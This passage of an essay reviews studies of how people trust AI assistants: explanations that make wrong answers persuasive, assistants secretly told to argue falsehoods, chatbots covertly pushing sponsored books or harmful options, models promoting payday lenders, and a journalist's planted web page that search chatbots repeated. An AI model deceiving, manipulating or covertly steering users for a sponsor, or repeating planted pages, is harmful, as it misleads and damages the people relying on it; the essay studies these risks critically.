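GPT-3 wrote poorly by current standards. One of its honest explanations was that Anthony Fauci hadn't won the Nobel Peace Prize because Barack Obama had won it in 2009. The sizes of the effects Danry and colleagues found are therefore weak evidence about current chatbots, whose explanations are more fluent and usually more relevant. But newer studies also find that explanations can make people accept more wrong answers.

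*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which 308 Americans answered eight difficult factual questions with help from a fictional assistant called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and GPT-4o wrote the explanations for them all. When no sources were given, explanations raised participants' agreement with right answers from 67.2% to 78.2%, and with wrong answers from 78.2% to 82.8%.

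Here the explanations did more good than harm. By the same calculation as before, they would improve average accuracy if Theta were right more than about 30% of the time, well below the 69% threshold for Danry and colleagues' headlines. The threshold is lower partly because people already followed most of Theta's wrong answers without an explanation, so adding one could not reduce accuracy much further. The researchers had chosen questions that most people got wrong by themselves.

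In this experiment, faulty logic was a useful warning sign. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, and none of the 12 for right answers did. One claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share about half. People agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent, so some people noticed the contradictions but most still accepted the answers. Someone trying to deceive them would have removed the contradictions, and with them this warning sign.

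*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) offers one reason why people miss such flaws. Its participants read chains of reasoning that contained errors, and their trust depended mainly on whether they agreed with the model's conclusion. Those who agreed more also detected fewer errors. Someone who already half believes a hoax will therefore scrutinize a faulty argument for it less than a faulty argument against it.

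Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave people problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam that most of them couldn't solve. The participants had to decide whether an AI's answer was right. The table shows how often they accepted it:

| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
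| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| The model's reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that one-sided explanations and the model's written-out reasoning persuade people whether or not the answer is right, but their figures support this only weakly. People accepted wrong answers just as often when they saw the reasoning, and with 25 people in each group, the rise from 54.2% to 58.0% could easily be due to chance. Showing arguments on both sides looks more promising but needs a larger test.

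People rated the one-sided arguments highest, finding 83% of them helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 56.5% for the model's own reasoning. But a separate model had written those arguments afterwards to justify an answer it was given.

### Why reasons make people less careful

Part of the effect is reasonable, because a person who can give specific reasons usually knows more than one who can't, and their opinion deserves more weight. Specific reasons from a language model are not the same sign of knowledge, because the model can easily produce equally specific reasons for either verdict.

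Part of the influence of explanations may have a less sensible cause. Danry and colleagues cite a 1978 experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer, in which people were more likely to agree to a request that came with a reason, even a trivial one. If the same is true of AI verdicts, some people are more likely to accept a verdict because it comes with an explanation, without really evaluating the explanation.

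Explanations also make people feel they have heard enough. In the experiment with Theta, 65.3% of people who saw a wrong answer without an explanation or sources wrote a follow-up question they would like to ask. With an explanation, only 27.6% did, and average confidence in their final answer rose from 4.92 to 5.47 on a seven-point scale. A person who gets a bare "yes, it's genuine" about a suspicious message may still ask why, and the answer could expose the mistake. They are less likely to ask if the chatbot has already given a plausible reason.

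## Five rounds of advice from an assistant that is always wrong

People often use the same assistant for months, so they might gradually learn how far to trust it even if they miss most of its mistakes. Jones, Wong and colleagues tested this in four preregistered experiments, reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants learned to rely less on a bad assistant if they found out the correct answer after each conversation. Without that feedback, an assistant that had been wrong all four times persuaded people about as often as one that had always been right.

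### Thirty questions and five conversations

Participants first answered 30 questions on their own, choosing between two answers and rating their confidence from 0% to 100%. Many of the questions had a tempting wrong answer. One was when a jar was half full if the sourdough starter in it doubles in size every day and fills the jar on day 10. The answer is day 9, not day 5. Another was what happens to the water level in a swimming pool when someone in a canoe on the pool drops a rock overboard. The level falls, but only 19% of people in a trial run got this right. Average accuracy in the trial run was 47%, slightly worse than guessing at random.

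Participants then discussed five of the questions by text with "an advisor", which in the first three experiments was OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The researchers warned them in the instructions that the advisor might not always be correct. For each question, the researchers secretly gave the model an answer to argue for and permission to lie. Conversations could last up to five minutes, though most were much shorter. Afterwards, the participant answered the question again.

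The first four conversations gave the assistant a track record. It argued for the correct answer in all four, in two or in none, depending on the participant's group. In the fifth conversation, it always argued against the participant's original answer, and the researchers measured how often participants switched.

### When people found out the right answers

In Experiment 1, 123 students saw the correct answer after each conversation. On the fifth question, the assistant persuaded 95% of the students if it had always been right before and 80% if it had been right half the time. It still persuaded 61% if it had always been wrong.

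The 61% is less alarming given that the fifth question was one each participant had felt very unsure about, with an average confidence of 21%. Someone that unsure might change their answer just by thinking again, and Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% would have switched by chance. People were also harder to persuade when they felt surer. On the earlier questions, which they had answered confidently, the always-wrong assistant persuaded 56% of those who disagreed with it in the first conversation and only 35% in the fourth.

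The conversations did make people much more confident. Average confidence on the fifth question rose from 21% to 76%, while accuracy went from 51% to 47%. Accuracy was unlikely to rise because the assistant argued for the right answer only about half the time on that question, but the design did not make such a large rise in confidence inevitable.

### When nobody told them

Experiment 2 repeated the procedure with 128 students who got no feedback. This time the assistant's record made no difference. On the fifth question, it persuaded 90% of students if it had always been right, 88% if it had been right half the time and 89% if it had always been wrong.

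These students did resist some of the false claims. During the first four conversations, the always-right assistant persuaded 83% of those who disagreed with it, while the always-wrong one persuaded 53%. Many students therefore rejected a false claim and then trusted the same assistant on another question. Jones and colleagues suggest that they felt sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the assistant was unreliable.

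The students also had very little to judge it by. Without feedback, people can use agreement as a clue, and Jaquiery and Yeung (2024), in *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy*, explain why this can be reasonable. If you are usually right and an adviser judges independently, a more accurate adviser will agree with you more often. On questions with two possible answers, the chance of agreement is:

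agreement = a × b + (1 − a) × (1 − b)

Someone who is right 80% of the time will agree with a perfect adviser on 80% of questions and with an always-wrong adviser on 20%, a difference that is easy to notice. But the students in Experiment 2 got only 49% of the questions right, so they would agree with a perfect adviser 49% of the time and with an always-wrong one 51%. The researchers removed this small difference by making every assistant agree with the student in exactly two of the first four conversations.

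The result of Experiment 2 therefore applies best to subjects that people know almost nothing about. Jaquiery and Yeung ran nine experiments in which people compared numbers of dots or dated historical events with help from computerised advisers. Even without feedback, people could partly distinguish accurate advisers from inaccurate ones, though they also favoured advisers that agreed with them. When choosing between an accurate adviser and one that agreed with them, people who had feedback overwhelmingly chose the accurate one, while preferences varied widely among people who didn't.

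An adviser's agreement with a person is poor evidence of its accuracy if the adviser adapts to what the person already thinks. A chatbot that tells users what they want to hear would seem more accurate than it is, especially to users who are usually right.

### Talking people out of a correct answer

The researchers ran the first two experiments at different times, so the students might have differed in other ways. In Experiment 3, they randomly decided which of 420 students got feedback. They also made the fifth question a harder test of persuasion by choosing the one each student had been most confidently right about. Average confidence was 95%, and the assistant always argued for the wrong answer. About half the students had conversations, while the rest saw only a hint telling them which answer was correct. The table shows how many gave up their correct answer:

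| Feedback | Assistant's record | Conversation | Hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Always right | 67% | 25% |
| Yes | Always wrong | 21% | 6% |
| No | Always right | 38% | 19% |
| No | Always wrong | 48% | 16% |

The four conversation figures in the abstract come from Experiment 3 alone, but a reader could easily take them for overall averages because they appear right after "4 experiments". The always-wrong assistant's apparent advantage without feedback, 48% compared with 38%, could easily be due to chance.

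Conversations persuaded 42% of students overall and hints persuaded 17%, so the arguments mattered. But a bad record also made the hints less persuasive. People may have learned how reliable the assistant's answers were, as they might with a weather forecast, without developing any special trust through conversation.

The 67% is the most troubling figure for anyone worried about compromised assistants. These students had all answered the questions correctly alone and were almost certain of their answers. After four honest conversations, one dishonest conversation changed most of their minds, and their accuracy fell to 33%. Feedback had confirmed that the assistant deserved their trust, and an attacker would want that trust before telling an important lie.

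### AI advisers and human advisers

OpenAI had retired GPT-4.5 by the time of Experiment 4, so the researchers switched to GPT-5. They recruited American adults online, and 263 of them received feedback and advice from either GPT-5 or another participant. Across the five conversations, people ended up choosing the AI's answer 83% of the time and the human adviser's answer 65% of the time.

Those figures include conversations in which the adviser agreed with the person from the start. On the fifth question, where the adviser always disagreed, the AI persuaded 90% of people after a perfect record and 55% after a mixed one. Human advisers persuaded 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance. People evidently gave the AI more credit for having been right.

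The human advisers, though, had to defend an answer chosen at random, often without knowing why it was correct. Even when arguing for the truth, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the AI. One said that helium makes a balloon "defy gravity". The experiment therefore compares an AI with uninformed strangers, and an expert might well have done better.

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) found a smaller gap when the human persuaders were paid for success. Quiz takers chose Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answer 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% for the human persuader's answer.

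### Does trust only go down?

Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI advisers starts high and is lost rather than gained. Experiment 4 provides good evidence that it starts high. In the first conversation, before the AI had any record, it persuaded 83% of those who disagreed with it. After it had given four correct answers, it persuaded 90%, which wasn't a significant increase.

The evidence that trust is only lost is weaker, because a success rate of 83% can't rise much. That figure also included more conversations in which the AI argued for the truth. A comparison that largely avoids this problem shows a rise from 74% to 90%, though this is only just statistically significant.

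In Experiment 3, which left more room for trust to grow, feedback seems to have reduced the always-wrong assistant's success from 48% to 21% and raised the always-right assistant's from 38% to 67%. With around 50 people in each group, the rise is unlikely to be due to chance. So people probably can gain trust in an assistant, at least when they have feedback and a firm opinion of their own.

In the study by Liu and colleagues, people answered ten questions, and on each one Claude argued at random for either the right or the wrong answer. Trust fell gradually, with the share of people choosing Claude's answer dropping by about one percentage point per question. The decline was clear only when Claude argued for the wrong answer. After people had confidently kept a right answer despite Claude's arguments against it, they chose Claude's answers 60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% otherwise.

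People who catch a falsehood may know more and be harder to persuade anyway. But there was no such drop with human persuaders, so knowledge probably isn't the whole explanation. These quiz takers also earned money for correct answers and had easier questions than the students, and both may have helped them notice that Claude was unreliable.

### Why the truth had so little advantage

In Experiment 1, the assistant persuaded 82% of students on the fifth question when it argued for a false answer and 76% when it argued for a true one, a difference that could easily be chance. It did not do worse with false answers even though false claims should be harder to defend, since the other person can ask awkward questions.

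When Jones and colleagues combined all four experiments, they found that the AI was more persuasive when it told the truth, but mainly with people who were already confident in their own answers. If someone was 50% sure, the AI was only about 1 percentage point more likely to persuade them when it was telling the truth. If they were 90% sure, the difference was about 17 points, mostly because people who were confident and right were hard to persuade.

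This offers limited protection. Participants were at least 90% confident in only 21% of their original answers, and 45% of those confident answers were wrong. People also tend to ask chatbots about things they are unsure of.

The advantage for the truth appears much larger in the results of Liu and colleagues, partly because many of their quiz takers would have chosen the right answer without Claude. They chose Claude's answer 88.6% of the time when it argued for the right one and 45.7% when it argued for the wrong one, but people who took the quiz alone already got 70.2% right.

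Accuracy gives a fairer comparison. It rose to 82.4% when Claude argued for the truth and fell to 55.1% when it argued for a falsehood. On balance, Claude corrected about 41% of the mistakes people would have made alone and spoiled about 22% of their right answers. Claude was therefore still more persuasive when it argued for the truth, which fits the pattern above, since these people knew more about the questions. But because they had more right answers to lose than mistakes to correct, the earlier break-even formula implies that Claude would have had to argue for the truth at least 55% of the time for them to benefit.

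The truth's advantage in the experiments by Jones and colleagues may have come partly from the AI giving up on falsehoods. It abandoned its position in 8% of the conversations in which it argued for a falsehood, but in only one of the 1,467 in which it argued for the truth. The AI had the most trouble with the sourdough question, because it is hard to explain how a starter that doubles every day could take five days to go from half full to full. GPT-5 never gave up in 702 conversations. The researchers had dropped some of the hardest positions to defend before testing it, but GPT-4.5 had sometimes given up even on the questions that remained. If newer models defend falsehoods more consistently, users will have one less sign that an AI is wrong.

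Human advisers were much less persuasive when arguing for something false than for something true. On the fifth question in Experiment 4, they persuaded 65% of people when the answer was true but only 33% when it was false. The AI persuaded 78% and 63%. Human advisers did worst, at 26%, when they had to defend a false answer they had rejected themselves. People who are good at spotting human lies may therefore overestimate their chances against an AI.

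### A mistake or a deception?

At the end of Experiment 1, students rated two possible explanations for the assistant's wrong answers on a scale from 1 (very unlikely) to 7 (very likely):

| Assistant's record | It made errors | Someone told it to argue for a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 4.3 | 4.2 |
| Right half the time | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Always wrong | 5.7 | 5.9 |

Jones and colleagues conclude that people are bad at telling ignorance from malice. Every group rated the two explanations about equally likely, which supports this. But students who had the always-wrong assistant strongly suspected deception, and they could reasonably have thought it was both badly informed and instructed to mislead them. The consent form had also told them that the study involved some deception. Someone who gets bad advice from a chatbot at home has no such hint and will probably assume it was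 a mistake.

The always-wrong assistant's consistent errors were also a clue that it was deceptive. An honest adviser who was guessing would get four two-choice questions wrong in a row only about 6% of the time. A real deceiver could avoid leaving this clue by being right about everything except what it wanted to deceive people about.

The two problems call for different responses. A user whose assistant is honest but bad at physics can still rely on it for recipes, but if the assistant is working for someone else, its good recipes are no evidence that it will be honest about which frying pan to buy.

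Suspicion didn't always change what people did, either. Students rated their willingness to follow the always-wrong assistant in real life at only 2.5 out of 7, yet 61% had just followed it. In Experiment 3, students without feedback rated the always-wrong assistant as more deceptive than the always-right one, but it persuaded them at least as often.

### Who resisted, and which tactics worked

People who enjoy thinking hard were more resistant, as in Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiments, but the effect was small. Someone one standard deviation above average on this trait was about 4 percentage points less likely to change their answer.

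Students who rated themselves as more knowledgeable about physics, logic or probability answered more of those questions correctly on their own, but they weren't harder to persuade. Jones and colleagues suggest that being willing to think carefully about an argument may protect people better than expertise. However, only 3% of the self-ratings were "advanced", so a physicist might still do much better on the physics questions.

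The researchers also had another AI model label the tactics in each conversation. Flattery and misleading statements were more common when the AI succeeded, while appeals to authority and phrases like "I see why you'd think that" were more common when it failed. This doesn't prove that flattery works, because the AI may have complimented people who were starting to agree and acknowledged the objections of those who weren't.

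Flattery in the AI's first message still predicted success after the researchers controlled for what the participant had written. But GPT-5 was still very persuasive even though it used flattery in only 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5 on the same questions. In the study by Liu and colleagues, Claude used words such as "absolutely" and "completely" more than the human persuaders did, and using these words was correlated with greater success. Liu and colleagues didn't test whether removing them would have made Claude less persuasive.

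### Where people get feedback

Some everyday tasks give feedback almost as quickly as the experiments did. A programmer can run the code a chatbot wrote, and a traveller soon finds out whether its directions lead to the station. These users have a good chance of learning where the assistant fails.

Jones and colleagues point out that feedback on much other advice is late, ambiguous or missing. The results of a diet or an investment may take years to appear. Someone who follows a chatbot's career advice and doesn't get the job can't tell whether the advice was bad or another candidate was better. Many questions about history, politics or other people's motives never get a definite answer.

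People follow this kind of advice anyway. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung et al., 2025), 2,302 British adults talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 75% of those who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the advice. More than 60% said they had followed it even when it was about something consequential or hard to reverse.

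The advice was rarely unsafe, so following it wasn't necessarily a mistake. But a large experiment found that it made no clear lasting difference to people's well-being compared with talking about hobbies, so one person is unlikely to learn from their own life whether the advice was any good.

Using a chatbot more doesn't seem to make people more sceptical of it by itself. Over repeated sessions with a chatbot in *Tailored to you* (2026), people became more inclined to take its advice and found it more useful. Both increases were very small, and they may have been justified if the advice was good.

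When people use an assistant to check for deception, the feedback they get also depends on what they do with the verdict. If the assistant wrongly calls an online shop fake, the user buys elsewhere and probably never finds out, but if it wrongly calls a fake shop genuine, the user finds out when the goods they paid for don't arrive. A user could therefore see the assistant's missed scams but few of its false alarms, and end up with a distorted idea of when to trust it.

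A deceiver can also fake the feedback. Some investment scams show victims an account balance that keeps rising until they try to withdraw the money. If a chatbot told a victim that the investment site was genuine, every rise in the balance would look like evidence that the chatbot was right.

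## A shopping assistant that favours sponsored products

The assistants in the last few experiments gave answers that were clearly right or wrong, but when someone is shopping, several products may suit them equally well. The company that runs the assistant can profit directly from favouring one of these products, and other companies may try to plant recommendations in the assistant.

Advertising has already reached chatbots. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google extended ads to the desktop version of its AI search summaries in May 2025 and that OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in January 2026. The ChatGPT ads reportedly reached about $100 million in annualised revenue within six weeks, although OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had once called advertising a "last resort". Users mainly need to know whether a company lets sponsors influence the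 recommendation itself or only pay for a separate ad.

### Five ways to sell a book

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) compared these possibilities in two preregistered experiments. The researchers asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 popular Kindle titles. The participants expected to receive the book but, for logistical reasons, later got its price in cash.

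The researchers made a random fifth of the displayed books "sponsored", so the sponsored books were on average as good as the others. Some participants used a search page. The rest used a chatbot, which displayed five books per search with the sponsored one first. It ran on one of five models: Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, DeepSeek v3.2, Qwen3 235b or Gemini 3 Pro. There were five conditions:

- **Search.** Each page listed ten books, with two unlabelled sponsored ones at the top.
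- **Chatbot, placement only.** The chatbot displayed the books with their ordinary catalogue descriptions and had instructions to ignore which one was sponsored.
- **Chatbot told to persuade.** The chatbot wrote its own description of each book. Its instructions were to push the sponsored one strongly and never reveal that it was doing so.
- **Persuasion with labels.** The chatbot pushed just as hard, but participants got a warning that it would promote some products, and each sponsored book had a "Sponsored" label.
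- **Hidden persuasion.** The chatbot had to push the sponsored book without arousing suspicion, for example by keeping its descriptions to a similar length.

The table shows how often people chose a sponsored book and how well they detected the steering:

| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed any bias | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, placement only | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% |
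| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% |
| Persuasion with labels | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% |
| Hidden persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% |

People choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book 20% of the time. Replacing the search page with a chatbot didn't significantly change how often people chose one, but telling the chatbot to persuade them to do so raised the rate by 34 percentage points. If about 27% of people would have chosen a sponsored book anyway, the instruction changed the choice of nearly half the rest. The five models didn't differ significantly in how persuasive they were.

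These results don't show how readily the models would do this to real customers, because in the two conditions without labels the models were told, truthfully, that participants had consented to being deceived. A dishonest company could make the same claim about its customers, though, and the model would have no easy way to check it.

### How the chatbots did it

The chatbots told to persuade praised nearly every sponsored book and few of the others, a gap of 96 percentage points. They were also 65 points more likely to connect the sponsored book to the user's tastes, and 43 points more likely to add plausible praise that had no support in the catalogue. Provably false praise was rare, with a gap of only 3 points.

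The models also made the other books sound worse. They attached caveats or warnings to these books 55 percentage points more often, and described them in a perfunctory way 42 points more often. Both tactics predicted a sponsored choice better than praise did. But the models praised almost every sponsored book, so the researchers had little variation for measuring the effect of praise. The models also chose their tactics during each conversation, so some tactics may have been a response to users who were already easy to persuade.

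This kind of steering is hard to catch by checking facts. A user could look up everything the chatbot wrote about the sponsored book and find little wrong, because much of the bias was in its unenthusiastic descriptions of the other four.

Chatbots told to hide their aim described products more evenly. The gap in flat descriptions fell from 42 points to 8, and the gap in personal appeals fell from 65 to 33. Hiding the aim also removed about 60% of the persuasive effect, measured against the placement-only chatbot. A company that hides its aim carefully therefore loses a lot of sales, and it may see little need to do so, since most people didn't notice even the unsubtle version.

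### Did anyone notice?

After choosing a book, participants said whether they had noticed any bias in the recommendations. Those who said yes marked the books they thought the system had favoured. The detection score is the share of marked books that were sponsored, and anyone who had noticed no bias scored zero.

Among people whose chatbot was told to persuade, 78% noticed no bias. Those who did notice were usually right about which books it favoured, scoring 80% on average, so the difficulty was in becoming suspicious. When the persuasion was hidden, people reported bias about as often as those using the search page. Search page users who suspected bias did little better than chance at naming the sponsored books.

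People also did not enjoy the experience any less when a chatbot was steering them. They rated it 4.16 on a five-point scale with the persuasive chatbot, the same as with the placement-only one and higher than the 3.85 for the search page. Customer satisfaction is therefore poor evidence that a shopping assistant is impartial.

### Labels and warnings

The warning and labels made people more likely to report bias, but 55.5% still chose a sponsored book, 5.7 points fewer than without them. That drop wasn't statistically significant, but this is weak evidence that labels have no effect, because the results are compatible with anything from a 15-point drop to a 4-point rise. The researchers also ran the labelled condition about three weeks after the unlabelled one, so they didn't randomly assign people between the two. Salvi and colleagues conclude that labels like those on existing shopping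 sites don't provide enough protection. I think this is right, because even a 15-point drop would have left people choosing sponsored books about twice as often as with the search page.

The detection score of 35.1% probably understates how many people saw the labels. People were asked about bias, and some may not call it bias when a shop openly advertises a product. Salvi and colleagues similarly suggest that people noticed the labels but didn't connect them to the chatbot's arguments. A label identifies the sponsored book, but readers have to work out for themselves that the sponsorship also explains the lukewarm description of the book next to it. The models sometimes made this harder by presenting sponsorship as a sign of quality.

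Requiring only labels would therefore leave most of this influence in place. Salvi and colleagues suggest keeping recommendations separate from commercial aims, having independent auditors inspect the assistant's instructions, or banning some persuasive techniques. The results for the placement-only chatbot give some support to the first idea. It displayed the sponsored book first, but its instructions gave it no reason to favour that book, and people chose it only slightly more often than chance.

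### What people did when they found out

Participants could keep their chosen book or take $1 instead. The book was kept by 37.6% of those who used the persuasive chatbot and 33.1% of those who used the search page, but the difference wasn't significant. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and let participants choose again. The share keeping their book fell by 5.2 points with the persuasive chatbot and by about the same amount in the other two persuasion conditions.

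Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbots created genuine conviction. But most people had already preferred a dollar to a book priced at $7.40 on average, and in a pilot with a $2 bonus almost everyone took the cash. People didn't care very much about these choices, and they might have resisted more when choosing a laptop or a pension.

The 5.2-point drop also looks small partly because only about 152 people in that condition had kept their book before learning about the sponsorship. Of these, 26, or about one in six, then gave it up. Some of the 152 had chosen an unsponsored book, so they had no reason to change their minds. If all 26 had sponsored books, and the 152 had chosen sponsored books as often as everyone else, more than a quarter of the people who had kept a sponsored book gave it up. Most still kept it, understandably, since a random well-reviewed novel may be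 enjoyable whoever paid to promote it.

### Steering people towards worse choices

The book experiment had no right answer, so it can't show whether the persuasive chatbots led people to choose badly. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), Sabour, Liu and colleagues gave 233 people hypothetical decisions in which one of the four options was clearly best for them.

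About half of the participants made financial decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy. The harmful options were a product that resembled an online scam, an over-budget product with unnecessary features, and a low-priced product with an expensive subscription. The other participants made emotional decisions, such as how to handle a conflict with a close friend. The best option was to deal with the problem constructively, and the harmful ones were avoiding it, venting without trying to solve it, and blaming oneself.

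Participants rated all four options, discussed them with an assistant based on GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and rated them again. The assistant had three versions. A neutral one tried to help the user. A manipulative one had a hidden goal, and scored 100 points for getting the user to prefer a particular harmful option, 50 for either of the other harmful ones and none for the best one. The third had the same goal plus a list of 11 psychological tactics, including flattery, guilt and false urgency.

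The table shows the share of decisions in which people moved to a harmful option, including from another harmful one, and the share in which they ended up favouring the best option, either by switching to it or by sticking with it.

| Assistant | Financial: moved to harmful | Financial: finished with best | Emotional: moved to harmful | Emotional: finished with best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 48.4% | 12.8% | 65.8% |
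| Manipulative | 61.4% | 14.9% | 42.3% | 36.9% |
| Manipulative with tactics | 59.6% | 15.8% | 41.5% | 39.8% |

Manipulative assistants could therefore steer people towards options that were worse for them, not just between equally good books. People chose the best financial option about half the time with the neutral assistant, but only about 15% of the time with either manipulative one. They were somewhat harder to steer in emotional decisions, perhaps because they trusted their own judgement more about their friends than about fitness trackers.

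The list of tactics made no significant difference to people's decisions. Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden goal is enough, which fits the book experiment, where a general instruction to persuade worked without any list of techniques. But their simpler manipulative assistant also had the participant's personality scores and instructions to consider the weaknesses associated with them. The comparison therefore shows that GPT-4o didn't need the list of tactics, but not that it would manipulate people equally well without the scores and those instructions.

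Most people didn't mention any suspicion of their assistant. In their written comments, 13.2% of people in the financial group who had the manipulative assistant mentioned signs of a hidden motive, as did 28.9% of those who had the tactics-trained one. In the emotional group, fewer than 10% of people with either version did. The researchers hadn't asked about hidden motives, so others may have had suspicions they didn't mention. Still, at least three quarters of people in every group described their assistant as helpful.

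It is less clear who is most vulnerable. Sabour and colleagues report that people with low self-esteem made more harmful financial decisions, but they tested 27 personal and situational factors in each of the two groups, and only two of the 54 tests were statistically significant. Chance alone would produce two or three. The researchers also excluded people with physical or mental illnesses to protect them, so the results may understate the danger to some of the people a manipulative assistant could harm most.

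Participants made imaginary purchases of products without brand names, so they could not lose money or look up reviews. Real buyers would have more reason to be careful and more ways to check the products.

### When people do recognise an advertisement

Other evidence suggests that users are quite good at spotting promotion. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 34 people about pairs of chatbot replies, one manipulative and one neutral. In one pair, a user asked what colour of light would help them fall asleep. The neutral reply recommended warm colours, while the other added a list of night lights to buy, with prices. Thirty-one of the 34 recognised this as manipulative.

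That is far above the 22.3% who noticed bias in the persuasive book chatbot, but Shi and colleagues made the task much easier. They asked about manipulation directly, and participants could see what an honest reply looked like. The participants were also all under 30 and used chatbots regularly.

The type of question probably matters too, because someone who asks for a book expects recommendations, while a list of products in reply to a question about sleep is suspicious. The shopper has to notice that one recommendation is more enthusiastic than it should be, which is difficult without an honest version for comparison. Subtler tactics were harder to spot even in the interviews, where only half the participants recognised excessive flattery as manipulative.

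### Asking for a table

Users may be able to avoid some steering without detecting it. Maier and colleagues repeated an experiment by Wu and colleagues in which a chatbot worked for a travel site with sponsorship deals. A simulated customer wanted to fly to Mumbai and could choose between two flights with similar schedules, a sponsored one for $1,200 to $1,500 and an unsponsored one for $500 to $700. Ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time on average. Two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, did so 53.0% of the time.

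The models' recommendations depended on more than the site's earnings. GPT-3.5 Turbo recommended the expensive flight in 10% to 15% of trials when the customer had $500, and in about 90% when the customer had $200,000. Whether the site earned a commission of 1% or 20% made little difference.

Maier and colleagues then added one of four short requests to the customer's message. The table shows how often the models still recommended the sponsored flight:

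| Customer's request | Ten open-weight models | Two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Disregard instructions to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest acceptable flight | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0% |

Asking for a table nearly eliminated the steering. Eleven of the twelve models then recommended the sponsored flight at most 1% of the time, and the other, a small IBM model, did so 8% of the time. Asking for a table also worked better than changing the travel site's instructions. When the researchers instructed GPT-4o to serve only the customer, it still recommended the sponsored flight 26% of the time, down from 45%.

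The table may explain only part of the effect, because the same request also told the model to choose the cheapest acceptable flight, and that instruction alone worked nearly as well. The instruction suits flights because price is easy to compare and the two schedules were similar, but it doesn't work for choosing a novel. A chatbot could also put its faint praise for the unsponsored books in a table as easily as in a paragraph.

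The customer's message also already contained both flights, so the chatbot couldn't leave out the cheaper one. A real shopper usually relies on the assistant to find the options and can't tell from a table what is missing. These models also had a fairly mild instruction to favour sponsors, whereas the book chatbots were told to push them hard. Asking for a table is still worthwhile because it takes almost no effort and puts the prices side by side, but a table from a shopping assistant isn't an independent comparison.

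Maier and colleagues make an exception for harmful products. In another test, they told the models to promote payday lenders, which offer short-term loans at very high interest, and then described a user in financial distress. The two OpenAI models promoted the lenders in all 200 trials, and the ten open-weight models did so in 958 of 1,000. The count included any mention of a lender, even a warning against it, but a manual check of 30 replies suggested this inflated the results by less than 2%.

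They argue that neither comparison websites nor better-informed users would solve this problem, because someone who urgently needs money can't shop around. That would leave only safety training, which teaches a model to refuse such promotions whatever its operator wants. But they didn't test the table request on the payday loans, and a table of interest rates might put some borrowers off. A table that listed only lenders, though, would leave out the possibility that the person shouldn't borrow at all.

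## Planted web pages, poisoned memory and altered instructions

Someone other than the company that runs an assistant can also use it to steer people. In the incidents described here, outsiders, and apparently one insider, targeted assistants that people already used and trusted.

### An invented hot-dog championship

In February 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain spent 20 minutes writing an article for his own website about which technology reporters could eat the most hot dogs. He ranked himself first, citing a South Dakota championship that doesn't exist. The security expert Schneier (2026) quotes his account in *Poisoning AI Training Data*. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini app and the AI Overviews above Google's search results were repeating the ranking. Anthropic's Claude wasn't fooled. The chatbots sometimes noted that the article might be a joke, so Germain updated it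 to say it wasn't, and for a while they seemed to take it more seriously.

Despite Schneier's title, training data probably had little to do with this, because companies don't usually retrain their models within a day. An assistant with web search looks for relevant pages and passes them to a language model, which writes an answer based on them. Hardly anyone else had written about hot-dog-eating reporters, so the model had little source material besides Germain's page. Researchers call a topic with little or no reliable coverage a data void.

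The answers soon changed. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* reports that Google's summary no longer named any champion. ChatGPT made up a list of hypothetical winners and, when pressed for real information, described Germain's title as fake. But by then Germain had explained the trick on the BBC's website and other journalists had written about it, publicity that a real deceiver would probably have avoided.

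Germain had also invented traffic police officers famous for hula-hooping. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, the interviewer searches for them during the conversation and gets an AI Overview that describes two as real. Correcting one false answer evidently doesn't stop the same method from working on another subject.

The method doesn't always work. A reporter at Business Insider published a rival hot-dog ranking with herself on top, and the AI still named Germain. He thinks his claim had an advantage because more pages mentioned it, including his BBC article explaining that it was false. If so, debunking a claim can sometimes help it spread.

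Germain also found more serious examples. Google's AI answers about hair transplant clinics in Turkey and companies selling gold for retirement accounts drew on the companies' own press releases, and a brand of cannabis gummies got an AI to describe its products as free from side effects.

### How often planted pages work

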